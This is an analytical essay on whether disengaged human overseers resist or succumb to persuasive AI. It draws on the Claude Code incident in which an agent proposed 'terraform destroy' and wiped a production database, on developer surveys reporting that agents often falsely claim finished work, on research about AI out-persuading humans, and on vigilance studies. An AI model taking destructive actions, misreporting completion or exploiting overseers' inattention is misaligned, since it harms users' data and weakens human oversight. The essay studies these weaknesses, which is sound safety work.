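# Overseer disengagement as a defense and a weakness against persuasive AI

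## Human overseers of AI and what disengagement means

In human oversight of AI, a person called the overseer watches, checks or approves what an AI system does and has the power to stop it. Overseers get bored, skim and lose focus, so they can miss faults. But AI systems can now write good arguments, and an overseer who barely reads them may be harder to persuade. Whether this protection is real, and how many faults go unnoticed because of disengagement, depends a good deal on what "disengaged" means.

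One real case has most of these elements. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Alexey Grigorev, who runs the data engineering teaching community DataTalks.Club, described setting up a second website from a new laptop. He was using Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure. Terraform keeps a "state" file that records the servers and databases it manages. Grigorev had left that file on his old computer, so Terraform started to build about a hundred resources where he expected five or six. He noticed the number and stopped the run.

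Grigorev told the agent to delete only the new resources and to show him the list first. Meanwhile, he transferred an archive containing the old state file, and the agent unpacked it into its working folder. Terraform's record now pointed to his live production database, but he did not notice. The agent then described deleting resources one by one as boring and proposed running "terraform destroy", which removes everything in the state file. Grigorev thought this made sense, and the command deleted the database and its backups. Amazon, which hosted the site, had kept a copy, and he recovered the data after about a day. An AI-written summary in the OECD's incident record *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) gives overreliance and insufficient safeguards as the causes.

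The first error Grigorev encountered was silent, and the second came with a one-line argument. Given what he believed, the argument was good, because destroying everything in the state file would have been quick and correct if the file had listed only the new resources. Looking in the folder might have saved him, but reading the argument more carefully would not have.

### Monitoring, intervening and the two ways to go wrong

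The framework *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides the overseer's work into two tasks. Monitoring means checking the system's behaviour and outputs against a standard, such as a performance threshold or a professional norm. Intervening means acting on what the overseer finds, by correcting an output, halting a process or passing the case to someone else.

To monitor well, overseers need to have the relevant information, notice it, and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an action that is still feasible in the time left. Grigorev could intervene, as he had shown when he stopped the first run. The information he needed was in the working folder, but he didn't notice it, and he then misread the agent's proposal too.

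This breakdown is useful because inattention seems mostly to impair noticing, while a persuasive message seems mostly to affect interpretation and the willingness to step in. The same drop in attention could therefore make an overseer worse at noticing problems but less susceptible to persuasion when interpreting them or deciding whether to step in.

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, an idea from the statistical theory of how observers tell signals from noise. An overseer can miss a fault and let it through, or raise a false alarm and stop a sound output or action. Both errors need counting, because an overseer can avoid all misses by refusing everything, or all false alarms by approving everything. No argument for approval will work on an overseer who refuses everything, but that overseer is no use to anyone. Anyone who says that disengagement protects overseers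 therefore needs to explain how it affects their handling of faults that nobody argued for, and how much good work it holds up.

Automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much, is related to disengagement and easily confused with it. Human-factors researchers knew it from aviation long before the current generation of AI. The overseer defers because the output came from a machine, even if the system made no argument for it. This can happen to overseers who are neither tired nor bored. A doctor may study a scan with full attention and still give the software's reading too much weight. Disengagement probably worsens automation bias, since an overseer who has stopped checking will find it easiest to defer, but relieving boredom would not necessarily remove the bias.

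### Four things "disengaged" can mean

Disengagement here means reduced attention or effort by an overseer who is still formally on duty. It includes lapses of attention, skimming, and not caring about the outcome. Distance imposed by a rule fits this definition badly but produces one of the same results.

A lapse is a period when the overseer takes in nothing from the task. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier work by Sterz and others that helps to separate lapses from indifference. According to that work, an effective overseer needs causal power (the means to intervene), epistemic access (enough knowledge to recognise a risk), self-control (not being exhausted or drunk, for example) and fitting intentions (wanting to do the job properly). A lapse is a failure of self-control, so an overseer who cares very much about the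 outcome can still stop paying attention for half a minute.

Not caring is a failure of intentions. The overseer may be wide awake and even read every word, but has no stake in whether the output is right. Employers can cause this with productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly, as Gaube and colleagues mention. The work itself can also cause it. Faas and colleagues ran four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 41 student answers to each of two exercises. Participants often checked the answers one by one, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about some other approaches, including concentrating on the tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade. This is a sensible way to stay interested, but it can miss errors in the other tests.

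Skimming means judging an item after reading only part of it. It seems to be very common among people who supervise coding agents. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 software practitioners how they handle an agent's permission requests. Just under half (47.7%) said they read the requests carefully, while 33.6% said they skim and 20.6% said they approve by default. Some look only at particular features, with 31.8% checking which file the request names and 25.2% focusing on the command or the title. A third also said they had become less careful over time. These are self-reports, so people are probably less careful than the figures suggest.

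Much of this skimming is a reasonable response to volume. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeats the point of using an agent to save time. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code the agents produce.

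The same survey gives a reason to think that disengagement varies by task, rather than being a trait that some overseers have and others lack. Wu and colleagues compared how carefully developers reviewed an agent's code with how closely they looked at the actions it asked to take, such as running a command or reading a file of passwords. Of the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference well within chance.

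Distance imposed by a rule is a different case. An organisation might forbid its reviewers to read an agent's explanations or chat with it, and have them judge only the proposed command, the changed code or the test results. These reviewers may be working very hard, but like a distracted colleague, they don't take in the AI's argument.

These conditions need not have the same effects. Take the moment when Grigorev's agent proposed "terraform destroy", and put a different overseer in his chair each time:

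- During a lapse, the overseer sees neither the folder nor the proposal. Everything turns on whether the agent waits for an answer.
- A skimmer picks up that there is a faster way to finish the job and misses the detail that would show what it deletes. The conclusion gets through without the evidence against it, which looks like a bad combination, though how bad is a question for experiments.
- An overseer who does not care reads the whole message and agrees, because agreeing is less work.
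- A reviewer working under a rule never sees the remark about boredom. They see a command and a list of what it would delete, with a production database on the list.

Only the last of these overseers has a good chance of catching the error, and only because the rule removed the argument but kept the overseer's attention on the work. Grigorev doesn't fit neatly into any of the four cases. He was half-watching the website as the command ran, which sounds like drift, but in the interview he named overconfidence in his own Terraform skills as his weakness.

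### Faults with and without an argument

An ordinary fault is a bad output or action that comes with no attempt to win the overseer's approval. The swapped state file was one. Fortune (2026) reported another from David Loker, vice-president of AI at the software company CodeRabbit. An AI assistant had written code that looked valid but rested on false assumptions about the company's systems. Loker thought it might have passed a quick review, and said it would have taken down the production database. Such faults are hard to see even for people who are looking for them. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 51% of developers said they had difficulty spotting problems in plausible-looking code.

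An argued fault comes with an argument meant to persuade the overseer to accept it. The argument need not be dishonest, and nothing in Grigorev's account suggests that the agent meant to mislead him. Resisting an AI's arguments is useful only to the extent that the arguments are bad. Earlier in the same job, Grigorev rejected the agent's good advice to keep the new website in a separate Terraform project. If he had been more open to persuasion then, he would probably have kept his database.

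The two kinds of fault are not sharply distinct. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 41% of developers said agents often claimed to have finished when parts of the work were missing or broken. A false claim of completion is a very small argument, but it gives the overseer a reason to stop checking. Practitioners have become somewhat suspicious of such claims. Of the 115 who answered the relevant question from Salerno and colleagues, 62.6% expressed doubt about whether agents do what they claim to be doing.

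The effect of disengagement also depends on whether the AI needs the overseer to act or only not to object. Inattention should offer some protection when the overseer has to do something, such as hand over a password or grant access to a system, because a person who is not listening is unlikely to do it. But if the AI only needs the overseer not to object, inattention may allow a harmful action to go ahead.

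Which case applies depends on whether items the overseer has not examined go through or are held by default. Grigorev had switched off permission requests, so commands went through by default. That is why the first run began while he was still taking in the number of resources. His role in the second run is less clear. The introduction to the interview describes a command he approved, but he said, "I saw it and didn't stop it".

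When permission requests are switched on, the agent has to wait for approval, and the item is held by default. The protection is weaker in practice, because one click releases the item and people who have seen many routine requests tend to stop reading them, a habit known as approval fatigue. Still, 61.7% of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues surveyed said they would never grant an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% said the same of full administrator rights. They gave these answers in a questionnaire, though, with nobody arguing for access.

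### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for "high-risk" AI systems, a class that includes many systems for hiring and some safety components of regulated products. A solo developer's coding agent would probably fall outside it. In the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as consolidated to 27 July 2026, the basic duty is one of design: people must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. The system has to reach its users in a form that enables the overseer, as appropriate and proportionate, to do five things:

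- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

The first three concern monitoring and the last two concern intervening. For remote biometric identification, which includes recognising faces at a distance, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

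Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it without changing its wording. The article will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act*, an implementation timeline updated in October 2026, gives the late arrival of technical standards as one of the reasons for the delay.

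Automation bias is the only cognitive bias that the Act names. Article 14 does not mention boredom, fatigue or systems that argue for their own outputs, although it does single out systems that make recommendations as likely to be relied on too much. Awareness of the bias may also do little to prevent it. Wu and colleagues found that 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no such knowledge. The gap remained after adjustment for how often and how long people had used agents. Knowing about incidents is not the same as knowing about one's own bias, and heavy users may differ in ways the survey did not capture, but the result gives little reason to expect that a warning will keep overseers alert.

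### Four views of the disengaged overseer

The law is written mainly for systems that fail by accident. Researchers in AI control, a branch of AI safety, plan for models that may work against their overseers, and they sometimes rely on human review to catch such models. It would help to know how a bored reviewer responds when the model starts to argue. Nobody seems to have run an experiment that varies how attentive overseers are and measures both how often an AI persuades them and how many faults they miss. People who take a position have to reason from related research on persuasion, sustained attention, fraud and the supervision of AI agents, and they arrive at four different views.

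One view is that disengagement protects overseers, because an argument can't persuade someone who hasn't taken it in. A second view is that disengagement mainly makes overseers miss faults, so errors that nobody argued for cancel out whatever protection it gives against clever arguments. A third view is that disengagement makes overseers easier to sway, since a half-attentive overseer still hears the AI's conclusion but no longer comes up with objections to it. A fourth view is that overseers should give their full attention to the work and little or none to the AI's case for it.

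## The view that disengagement protects against persuasion

The idea that an argument can't persuade people it never reaches is much older than AI oversight. Psychologists and political scientists developed careful versions of it for audiences and voters decades ago.

### Reception times yielding

In 1968 the psychologist William McGuire divided persuasion into two steps. The first, reception, covers attention and comprehension, as Chaiken (1980) noted in summarising this line of research. The second, yielding, means accepting the message once it has arrived. A message persuades only if both steps happen, so the probabilities multiply:

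probability of persuasion = probability of reception × probability of yielding after reception

Someone who follows an argument closely takes in more of it but is probably also better at spotting its flaws, so the same quality can raise reception and lower yielding. Suppose the model's probability of reception is x and its probability of yielding is 1 − x. The chance of persuasion is then x(1 − x), which is 0.09 when x is 0.1, peaks at 0.25 when x is 0.5, and falls back to 0.09 when x is 0.9. Under these assumptions, moderately attentive people are the easiest to persuade because they take in much of the argument and resist only some of it.

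On these numbers, disengagement can either lower or raise an overseer's risk. Dropping from 0.5 to 0.1 cuts the risk by almost two thirds, but dropping from 0.9 to 0.5 nearly triples it. An overseer who starts at 0.9 has to drop to 0.1 just to get back to the original risk, so boredom helps an alert overseer only if it is close to total.

The numbers are invented, though, and the assumption that yielding falls in step with attention is doing most of the work. Two alternatives seem at least as plausible for someone who oversees a capable AI. One is that the AI argues so well that close attention helps only a little, so that yielding is 1 − x/2. The other is that resistance comes from what the overseer already knows. An engineer with a firm rule against deleting production databases doesn't have to think up objections to each new proposal, so yielding might stay at 0.1 however closely the engineer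 reads. The chance of persuasion comes out very differently in the three cases:

| Reception (x) | Attention helps a lot (yielding = 1 − x) | Attention helps a little (yielding = 1 − x/2) | Prior knowledge does the work (yielding = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.095 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.495 | 0.09 |

In the last two columns, any loss of attention makes persuasion less likely. More generally, if the chance of yielding at attention level x is 1 − kx, the risk of persuasion peaks at x = 1/(2k). When k is one half or less, this peak is at or above full attention, so paying less attention always lowers the risk.

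This is the best form of the argument for disengagement because it requires only that attentive people are not much better than bored people at rejecting bad arguments. That becomes easier to believe as AI becomes more persuasive.

The argument fails if yielding rises sharply as attention drops. That could happen if coming up with objections takes effort, and in experiments published in 1976, distraction did make weak arguments more persuasive. The model also oversimplifies skimming by treating a message as either received or not, when a skimmer takes in part of it.

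McGuire mainly wanted to explain why some kinds of people are easier to influence than others, and most tests of the model have the same focus. Nancy Rhodes and Wendy Wood pooled studies of this kind in a 1992 meta-analysis. They found that people with moderate self-esteem were easier to influence than people with low or high self-esteem, which is the hump in the first column of the table. There was no hump for intelligence, because less intelligent people were easier to influence than more intelligent people, as if the gain in resistance outweighed the gain in reception at every level of intelligence.

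So only one of the two traits fits the hump. Neither is much of a guide to boredom, because self-esteem and intelligence are lasting traits, while attention can change within a minute, and an intelligent overseer who has stopped reading is still intelligent. Such a person belongs in the last column of the table if they keep their usual resistance while taking in less, but not if that resistance depends on thinking hard at the time.

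### Why inattentive voters can be hard to move

The political scientist John Zaller brought the two steps into the study of public opinion in his 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*. His receive-accept-sample model adds a third step. People receive political messages, accept some of them, and sample whichever accepted ideas come to mind first when a pollster asks for an opinion. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller (2012) described the model as a formal version of earlier work by McGuire and others, with political leanings added as a source of resistance.

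Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare reproduce the two most relevant assumptions. The more engaged people are with an issue, the more likely they are to encounter and understand messages about it. People resist arguments that clash with their political leanings, but only if they know enough to notice the clash.

The least attentive citizens can be surprisingly hard to persuade because, although they have few defences, very few messages reach them. The most attentive hear nearly every message and know which side it comes from. People in the middle hear a fair amount but don't always know how to judge it.

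Zaller's main example is the Vietnam War. Between 1964 and 1966, arguments for the war were more prominent than arguments against it. Moderately informed liberals became more supportive of the war in that period, while highly informed liberals turned against it as antiwar messages began to appear.

Another of Zaller's examples is a study by Thomas Carsey and Geoffrey Layman, who followed the same Americans through the 1990s, as the two main parties took opposite sides on abortion. Well-informed partisans who didn't see abortion as an especially important issue tended to adopt their party's position, while the less informed showed no systematic change.

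Attention did not protect these well-informed partisans, because the message came from their own side and they had no reason to resist it. Opinions about the budget deficit followed the same pattern. In 2007, under a Republican president, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to call the deficit a very important problem, but by 2011, under a Democratic president, Republicans were more likely to say so. In both years the gap between the parties was widest among the best informed.

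An overseer who has worked happily with a coding agent for months may be in a similar position. If the overseer trusts the agent, paying close attention to its explanations could lead them to agree more rather than scrutinize more. Disengagement should therefore offer the most protection against an AI that the overseer likes, which is probably also when people worry least about manipulation.

Zaller expected inattention to offer no protection against very intense messages, because these reach everybody, and people who know little have nothing to resist them with. According to Wikisum's *Zaller*, a set of graduate students' notes on the book, the least aware people are the easiest to influence when the flow of information is heaviest, as in a presidential election. A coding agent that attaches a reason to every permission request, all day, seems closer to a presidential campaign than to an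 obscure policy debate.

Zaller's model of voters also doesn't transfer neatly to overseers. By "awareness" he means something close to political knowledge, which people build up over years. Voters who score low on it have little knowledge and receive few messages, while a bored security engineer misses the messages but still has the expertise. That expertise could make the engineer harder to persuade, but in Zaller's model it works by letting people notice that a message clashes with what they believe, which bored people are bad at.

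### An AI that wins by volume

More recent evidence suggests that full attention is a weak defence against current AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. Nobody told the participants whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

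The AI persuaders included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, instructed to persuade by giving information. Their human rivals included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the policy topics themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Forty-three of the debaters later had two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, and then made a second attempt. The human rivals also included 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 persuasive conversations in their careers.

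| Human persuaders | Shift in attitude compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Online workers who did best in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coached debaters, the lead is measured against the AI in the same experiment, where the AI did slightly better than its average across all three experiments. Participants who initially disagreed with the proposal were not very resistant. After talking to the AI, 48% of them supported it, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders.

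In the fourth experiment, which measured an action, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence over the control group, while canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years fundraising for the charity raised it by about 7 pence.

The most relevant result for a disengaged overseer comes from the second experiment, in which Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write messages roughly as long as the debaters' and wait as long as they did before sending them. Without these limits, the AI answered within a second and wrote 294 words per message, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. The limits eliminated the AI's lead over the coached debaters (0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6). The conversations had as many turns as before, but the number of checkable factual claims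 in each fell from about 37 to about 12.

Across all the human and AI groups in the first two experiments, the average number of claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion between groups, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants seemed largely unable to tell accurate claims from false ones. Their sense that a partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05).

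This supports the view that disengagement protects against persuasion. If attentive people can't tell true claims from false ones, their attention gives them little resistance, and they seem to fit the middle column of the earlier table. And if an AI persuades through the quantity of its claims, an overseer who takes in a third of what it writes is in some ways like a person who talked to the handicapped AI.

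The comparison also suggests that skimming would protect an overseer only partly. The handicap removed about two thirds of the AI's claims but reduced its effect by only 30%, from about 14 points to a little under 10. Each further claim seems to add less than the one before. If skipping claims has the same effect as removing them, an overseer who skips two thirds of an AI's case would still be persuaded about 70% as much.

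Whether reading less protects against persuasion is an open question. Hackenburg and colleagues varied what the AI sent, not how much of it people took in. They also screened out people who weren't properly engaging with the task, which is roughly how a disengaged overseer behaves.

The handicap shortened the AI's messages and slowed them down, giving participants a minute and a half between messages to think of objections. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the unrestricted AI's long, fast messages may have left people less chance to counterargue. If that is why speed and length mattered, the handicapped AI was less persuasive because people were thinking more, and an overseer who is thinking less would likely be easier to persuade.

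Some indirect evidence counts against the idea that the AI simply overwhelmed people. Opinions that people adopt without much thought tend to fade sooner, so if it had, its effect should have faded faster than that of the human persuaders. The AI's effect lasted at least as well. Five to ten months later, it had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

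It is also unclear why the number of claims matters. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one that convinces a particular person. In both cases people have to take the claims in, so an overseer who reads fewer of them should be safer. But Hackenburg and colleagues mention another possibility, that people treat a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. If so, skimming would give no protection, because an overseer can see that a message is long and full of figures without reading it. Only a real lapse in attention or a rule that hides the message would help.

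Persuaders do seem to need sustained attention, and they often can't get it. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that limited attention has long made it hard to change opinions at scale, and that 14 minutes of continuous conversation is hard to get from people who aren't paid for it. An overseer who handles a permission request in five seconds gives an AI far less attention than that. But the AI in these experiments had to shift a political opinion, while an AI seeking approval for a command may need only a click.

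### Does everyone move by the same amount?

The main objection is that differences between audiences may hardly matter. The political scientist Alexander Coppock has tested who responds to persuasive information, beginning with 20 survey experiments in *Positive, Small, Homogeneous, and Durable* (Coppock, 2016), and has found that nearly everyone does. In a draft of his later book, *Persuasion in Parallel* (Coppock, 2019), he argued that people of all kinds update their views in the same direction and by about the same amount. The typical change is small, around five percentage points for a message such as an opinion article or a video advertisement, and a third to a half of it remains after ten days.

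In one of these experiments, Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby gave people a 1,000-word newspaper article by Senator Rand Paul, a Republican, in favour of a flat income tax. Control groups read nothing. One sample was about 1,000 online workers, and the other was policy professionals such as journalists, lawyers and congressional staff. Democrats and Republicans started more than a point apart on a seven-point scale among the online workers, and about two and a half points apart among the professionals. In both samples, members of both parties moved between half a point and a full point towards the flat tax.

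If arguments move everyone by about the same amount, boredom may not protect an overseer. Coppock's own disagreement with Zaller is narrower, however. He objects that Zaller's model allows for backlash, in which an argument pushes some people the other way. By the time he published *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), he had concluded that backlash is rare to nonexistent. The protective view doesn't depend on backlash, since it only requires bored people to move less.

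Coppock's results can also be read as support for the protective view. His experiments showed people the message directly, so they mostly measure what happens after it is received. In McGuire's terms, they suggest that yielding is about the same for everyone. If so, when disengagement reduces reception, persuasion falls in proportion. Persuasion would then have no hump at moderate attention, and being half-attentive would not carry the extra risk that the hump implies.

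There is some reason to doubt this reading. Some people who received Paul's article must have skimmed it, and online workers earning a small fee had less reason to read it carefully than policy professionals did. If skimming gave much protection, the professionals would probably have changed their views noticeably more than the online workers, but they didn't. This is only a hint, because Coppock compared people by characteristics such as party, education and age, not by how closely they read.

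Studies of real campaigns come closer to separating the two steps. In *The RAS Model*, Dobrzynska and Blais (2005) tested Zaller's ideas on the 1988 Canadian election, which was fought almost entirely over a free trade agreement with the United States. They used a survey of 3,609 voters conducted over 47 days. Reception worked roughly as Zaller expected. Among the most politically aware third of voters, 65% knew where the parties stood on ties with the United States, compared with 30% of the least aware third.

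Yielding did not match Zaller's model, which implies that the most aware voters should have moved the most. Among voters who knew the parties' positions and were already inclined against the agreement, Dobrzynska and Blais estimated that the probability of supporting it fell over the campaign by 0.66 for the least aware and 0.55 for the most aware. Low awareness made voters less likely to hear the message, but it did little or nothing to help them resist it once they had heard it. For an overseer, disengagement would therefore protect only by preventing the AI's case from being received at all.

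In *The Uniform Nature of Mass Opinion*, Enns (2007) takes the objection further by questioning whether receiving fewer messages matters either. Suppose the news carries 20 liberal messages and 10 conservative ones on some issue. An attentive person who receives 90% of them gets 18 liberal messages and 9 conservative ones, while an inattentive person who receives 10% gets 2 and 1. For both people, two thirds of the messages are liberal. If people respond to the balance of what they hear, the two should change their minds together.

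People who pay little attention to politics often seem to change their views in step with those who follow it closely. Enns used education and vocabulary as stand-ins for political awareness, and compared how different groups of Americans changed their views on the Vietnam War, defence spending and the general role of government. The most and least aware groups changed their views at the same time and in the same direction. Enns also offers an explanation of how people who barely follow the news can keep up. When American forces killed Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the leader of al-Qaeda in Iraq, in 2006, many people who saw the headlines had never heard of him and soon forgot his name, but they still came away with the impression that the war was going better.

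An overseer could pick up the impression that a command is fine in the same way. The overseer is in one respect worse off than the voter, because voters usually hear from two sides, while a coding agent explaining why its own command is safe is often the only one making a case. Even if the overseer takes in little of that explanation, all of it favors approval.

Enns studied opinions over months and years, and the time scale makes a large difference. Someone with an independent 10% chance of receiving each message has a 90% chance of missing a single message, a 35% chance of missing all of ten, and a 4% chance of missing all of thirty. Inattention may therefore be a reasonable defense against an AI that gets one chance to make its case, such as a stranger's chatbot asking for a password, but it is a poor defense against an agent that works with the same overseer every day and gives the same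 reassurance with each request.

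## The view that disengagement leaves faults unseen

An overseer who has stopped following an AI's explanations has usually stopped following its work too. Most faults probably come with no argument, and ignoring the AI's arguments does not help the overseer catch them. Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied how people miss rare events, and their experiments give some idea of how much a bored overseer misses and why.

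### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British airmen over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for the small blips that marked German submarines. They missed more blips the longer they watched, although they were well trained and had good reason to care. In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began investigating why, as Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) recount in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*.

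Mackworth imitated the radar with a single black pointer on a blank clock face. The pointer moved 0.3 inches every second but occasionally jumped 0.6 inches, according to *Vigilance*, Judi See's 2014 review for Sandia National Laboratories. Participants had to press a key whenever they saw a double jump. There were 12 of these in every 20 minutes, as Shalev notes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, so about 1% of the pointer's moves were signals. The longest watch lasted two hours.

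Detection fell by about 10% after the first half hour and then declined more slowly for the rest of the session, according to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*. Many later experiments found the same pattern, now known as the vigilance decrement. The decline is typically complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it comes in the first 15, so an overseer can start missing things early in a shift.

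A half-hour break after the first 30 minutes restored performance completely. A telephone call also helped. Some participants watched the clock while waiting for instructions by phone, which made them perform worse overall. An hour into the watch, a caller encouraged them to try harder, and they immediately detected many more signals. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a history of the field, classes the call as an interruption and reports that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. If so, the ringing may have helped more than the message. Feedback on performance also helped, and so did amphetamines for a short time, as Noyes mentions in a brief account of this work.

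Mackworth gave some participants a second display showing an aircraft that would enter a "danger zone" after an hour, and told them to be on high alert and expect more signals at that point. The warning didn't improve their performance. This suggests that telling overseers which of an agent's actions are risky may not keep them alert.

### Sensitivity, criterion and lapses

A falling detection rate means that people are missing more signals, but this can happen for several reasons. Signal detection theory separates some of them. Suppose an overseer looks at each action an AI proposes and forms an impression of how suspicious it is. Faulty actions look more suspicious on average, but some sound actions look odd and some faulty ones look fine. The theory treats the impressions of sound and faulty actions as two overlapping bell curves, which have the same spread in the simplest version.

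Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The criterion is the level of suspicion at which the overseer objects. Objecting to a faulty action is a hit, and objecting to a sound one is a false alarm. If the criterion lies k standard deviations above the average sound action, then:

hit rate = Φ(d′ − k)

false alarm rate = Φ(−k)

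Here Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point z standard deviations above its average. With a sensitivity of 2 and a criterion midway between the averages, k is 1. The overseer catches Φ(1), or 84%, of the faults and objects to Φ(−1), or 16%, of the sound actions. There are at least three ways for this overseer to get worse:

| What changes | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84% | 16% |
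| The criterion rises by 1 | 50% | 2% |
| The overseer lapses on 20% of items | 67% | 13% |
| Sensitivity falls to 1.5 and the criterion stays put | 69% | 16% |

An overseer with a stricter criterion can tell faults from sound actions as well as before but needs more evidence before objecting. An overseer who lapses on a fifth of the items takes in nothing from them and lets them pass, so the rates of objecting to faults and to sound actions both fall by a fifth. When sensitivity falls, faults look less suspicious than before, while sound actions look the same.

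A stricter criterion is easy to confuse with lapses because both reduce hits and false alarms together. Raising the criterion by 0.55 would give the same 67% hit rate as the lapses, but false alarms on 6% of sound actions instead of 13%. A researcher who put the lapsing overseer's 67% and 13% into the standard formulas would calculate that sensitivity had fallen to 1.6 and the criterion had become slightly stricter, although neither had changed. Klein and Feltmate make the same point about periods when observers stop responding.

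Another problem is that false alarms are very rare in most of these experiments, which makes it hard to tell a higher criterion from lower sensitivity. In an easier task, with a sensitivity of 4 and k at 3, the observer catches 84% of signals and raises about 1.3 false alarms per thousand harmless events. If the criterion rises by 1, hits drop to 50% and false alarms almost disappear. If sensitivity falls by 1 instead, hits also drop to 50%, but false alarms stay at 1.3 per thousand. The two cases therefore differ by only about one false alarm per thousand harmless events. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, call this a floor effect and argue that it undermines much of what psychologists have concluded about vigilance.

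### What declines during a watch?

The argument over which of these changes causes the vigilance decrement began in 1963, when Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory concluded that observers adopted a stricter criterion, and Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor concluded that observers lost sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate point out that Broadbent and Gregory's participants hadn't shown a decline in hits, which makes their study an odd basis for a theory of the decline. But Broadbent and Gregory did a second study in 1965 and again found no fall in sensitivity.

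Jane Mackworth used a harder clock, on which the hand moved smoothly and the signal was a pause of a fraction of a second. Mackworth (1965), in *Decision Interval and Signal Detectability in a Vigilance Task*, gives the figures for a group that watched it for an hour and could respond once every five seconds:

| Minutes on watch | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 70% | 1.4% |
| 10–20 | 59% | 1.2% |
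| 20–30 | 45% | 0.8% |
| 30–40 | 46% | 1.9% |
| 40–50 | 42% | 1.0% |
| 50–60 | 44% | 1.4% |

These results look like a loss of sensitivity, since hits fell from 70% to 44% while false alarms ended where they began. If a shift in criterion alone had caused that fall, false alarms should have dropped to about 0.2%. Lapses are harder to rule out because they would have lowered false alarms only to about 0.9%, and the rate varied by more than that drop from one period to the next. The rate is also based on very few events, little more than one false alarm per person in ten minutes.

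In 1979 Raja Parasuraman proposed, as a compromise, that sensitivity falls only when events come quickly and observers have to compare each one with a standard held in memory. In other tasks, he thought, people just become more reluctant to report a signal. But in 1995 See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity fell in the great majority of them, including many slow tasks and tasks that made no demands on memory.

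David Thomson, Derek Besner and Daniel Smilek challenged that conclusion in 2016, arguing that false alarms in modern vigilance tasks are too rare to measure sensitivity properly. They asked people to watch a stream of words and respond to any four-legged creature. For one group, all the other words named everyday objects. The second group also saw lures, the names of creatures without four legs, which produced more false alarms. When the researchers compared targets with lures, the criterion had become stricter but sensitivity hadn't fallen. When they lumped the lures together with the everyday objects, sensitivity again appeared to fall.

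Fraulini and colleagues (2017), in *A critical examination of research theoretical underpinnings*, disputed the theory and methods behind this criticism. Klein and Feltmate agree with them that Thomson and colleagues ignored large parts of the literature, and think it would be wrong to conclude that sensitivity never falls.

A better method is to vary how strong the signals are. Plotting the share of "yes" responses against signal strength gives an S-shaped curve, and each kind of decline changes it differently. A stricter criterion shifts the curve sideways, and a loss of sensitivity makes it less steep. Lapses lower the top, because a person who took in nothing misses even an obvious signal. If an overseer missed only borderline faults, that would suggest a strict criterion, while occasionally missing a glaring one would suggest lapses.

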